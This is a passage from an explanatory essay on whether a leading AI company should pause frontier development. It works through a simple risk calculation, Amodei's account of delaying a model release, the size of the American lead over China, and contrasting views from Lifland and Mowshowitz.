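Both the case for a cautious leader and the reply to it can be right, depending on the length of the pause. For example, suppose the leader's AGI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a pause would cut this to 5%, and a less careful rival's AGI has a 30% chance. If $q$ is the probability that the rival overtakes the leader during the pause, then pausing reduces the overall risk when

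$$5\%(1-q) + 30\%\,q < 10\%, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q < 20\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but they show why even a careful company might accept a short pause but refuse a long one. If the rival were as careful as the leader, being overtaken would matter much less.

Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches. However, this was mainly a delay in release. Anthropic could still use the model in its own research, so competitors may have caught up with its released products but not with its internal work.

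The larger problem with Amodei's plan is that he wants more time than the American lead provides. He estimates that lead over China at rarely more than 6–12 months. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a pause by every American company could delay AGI by at most that long. An extra two years would be possible only if China also slowed down or export controls put it further behind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. In *On Dario's Second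 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that the United States has other ways to hold China back.

The best time for a leading company to use its lead to pause depends on when AGI will arrive. A company that expects AGI in 2027 and leads by a few months might save that time for the last and most dangerous models, since pausing now may leave it too little time to pause later. A company that expects AGI in 2040 can't save its lead for that long, because the best model changes every few weeks. It loses little by pausing now, but the pause will probably have no lasting effect on who builds AGI.
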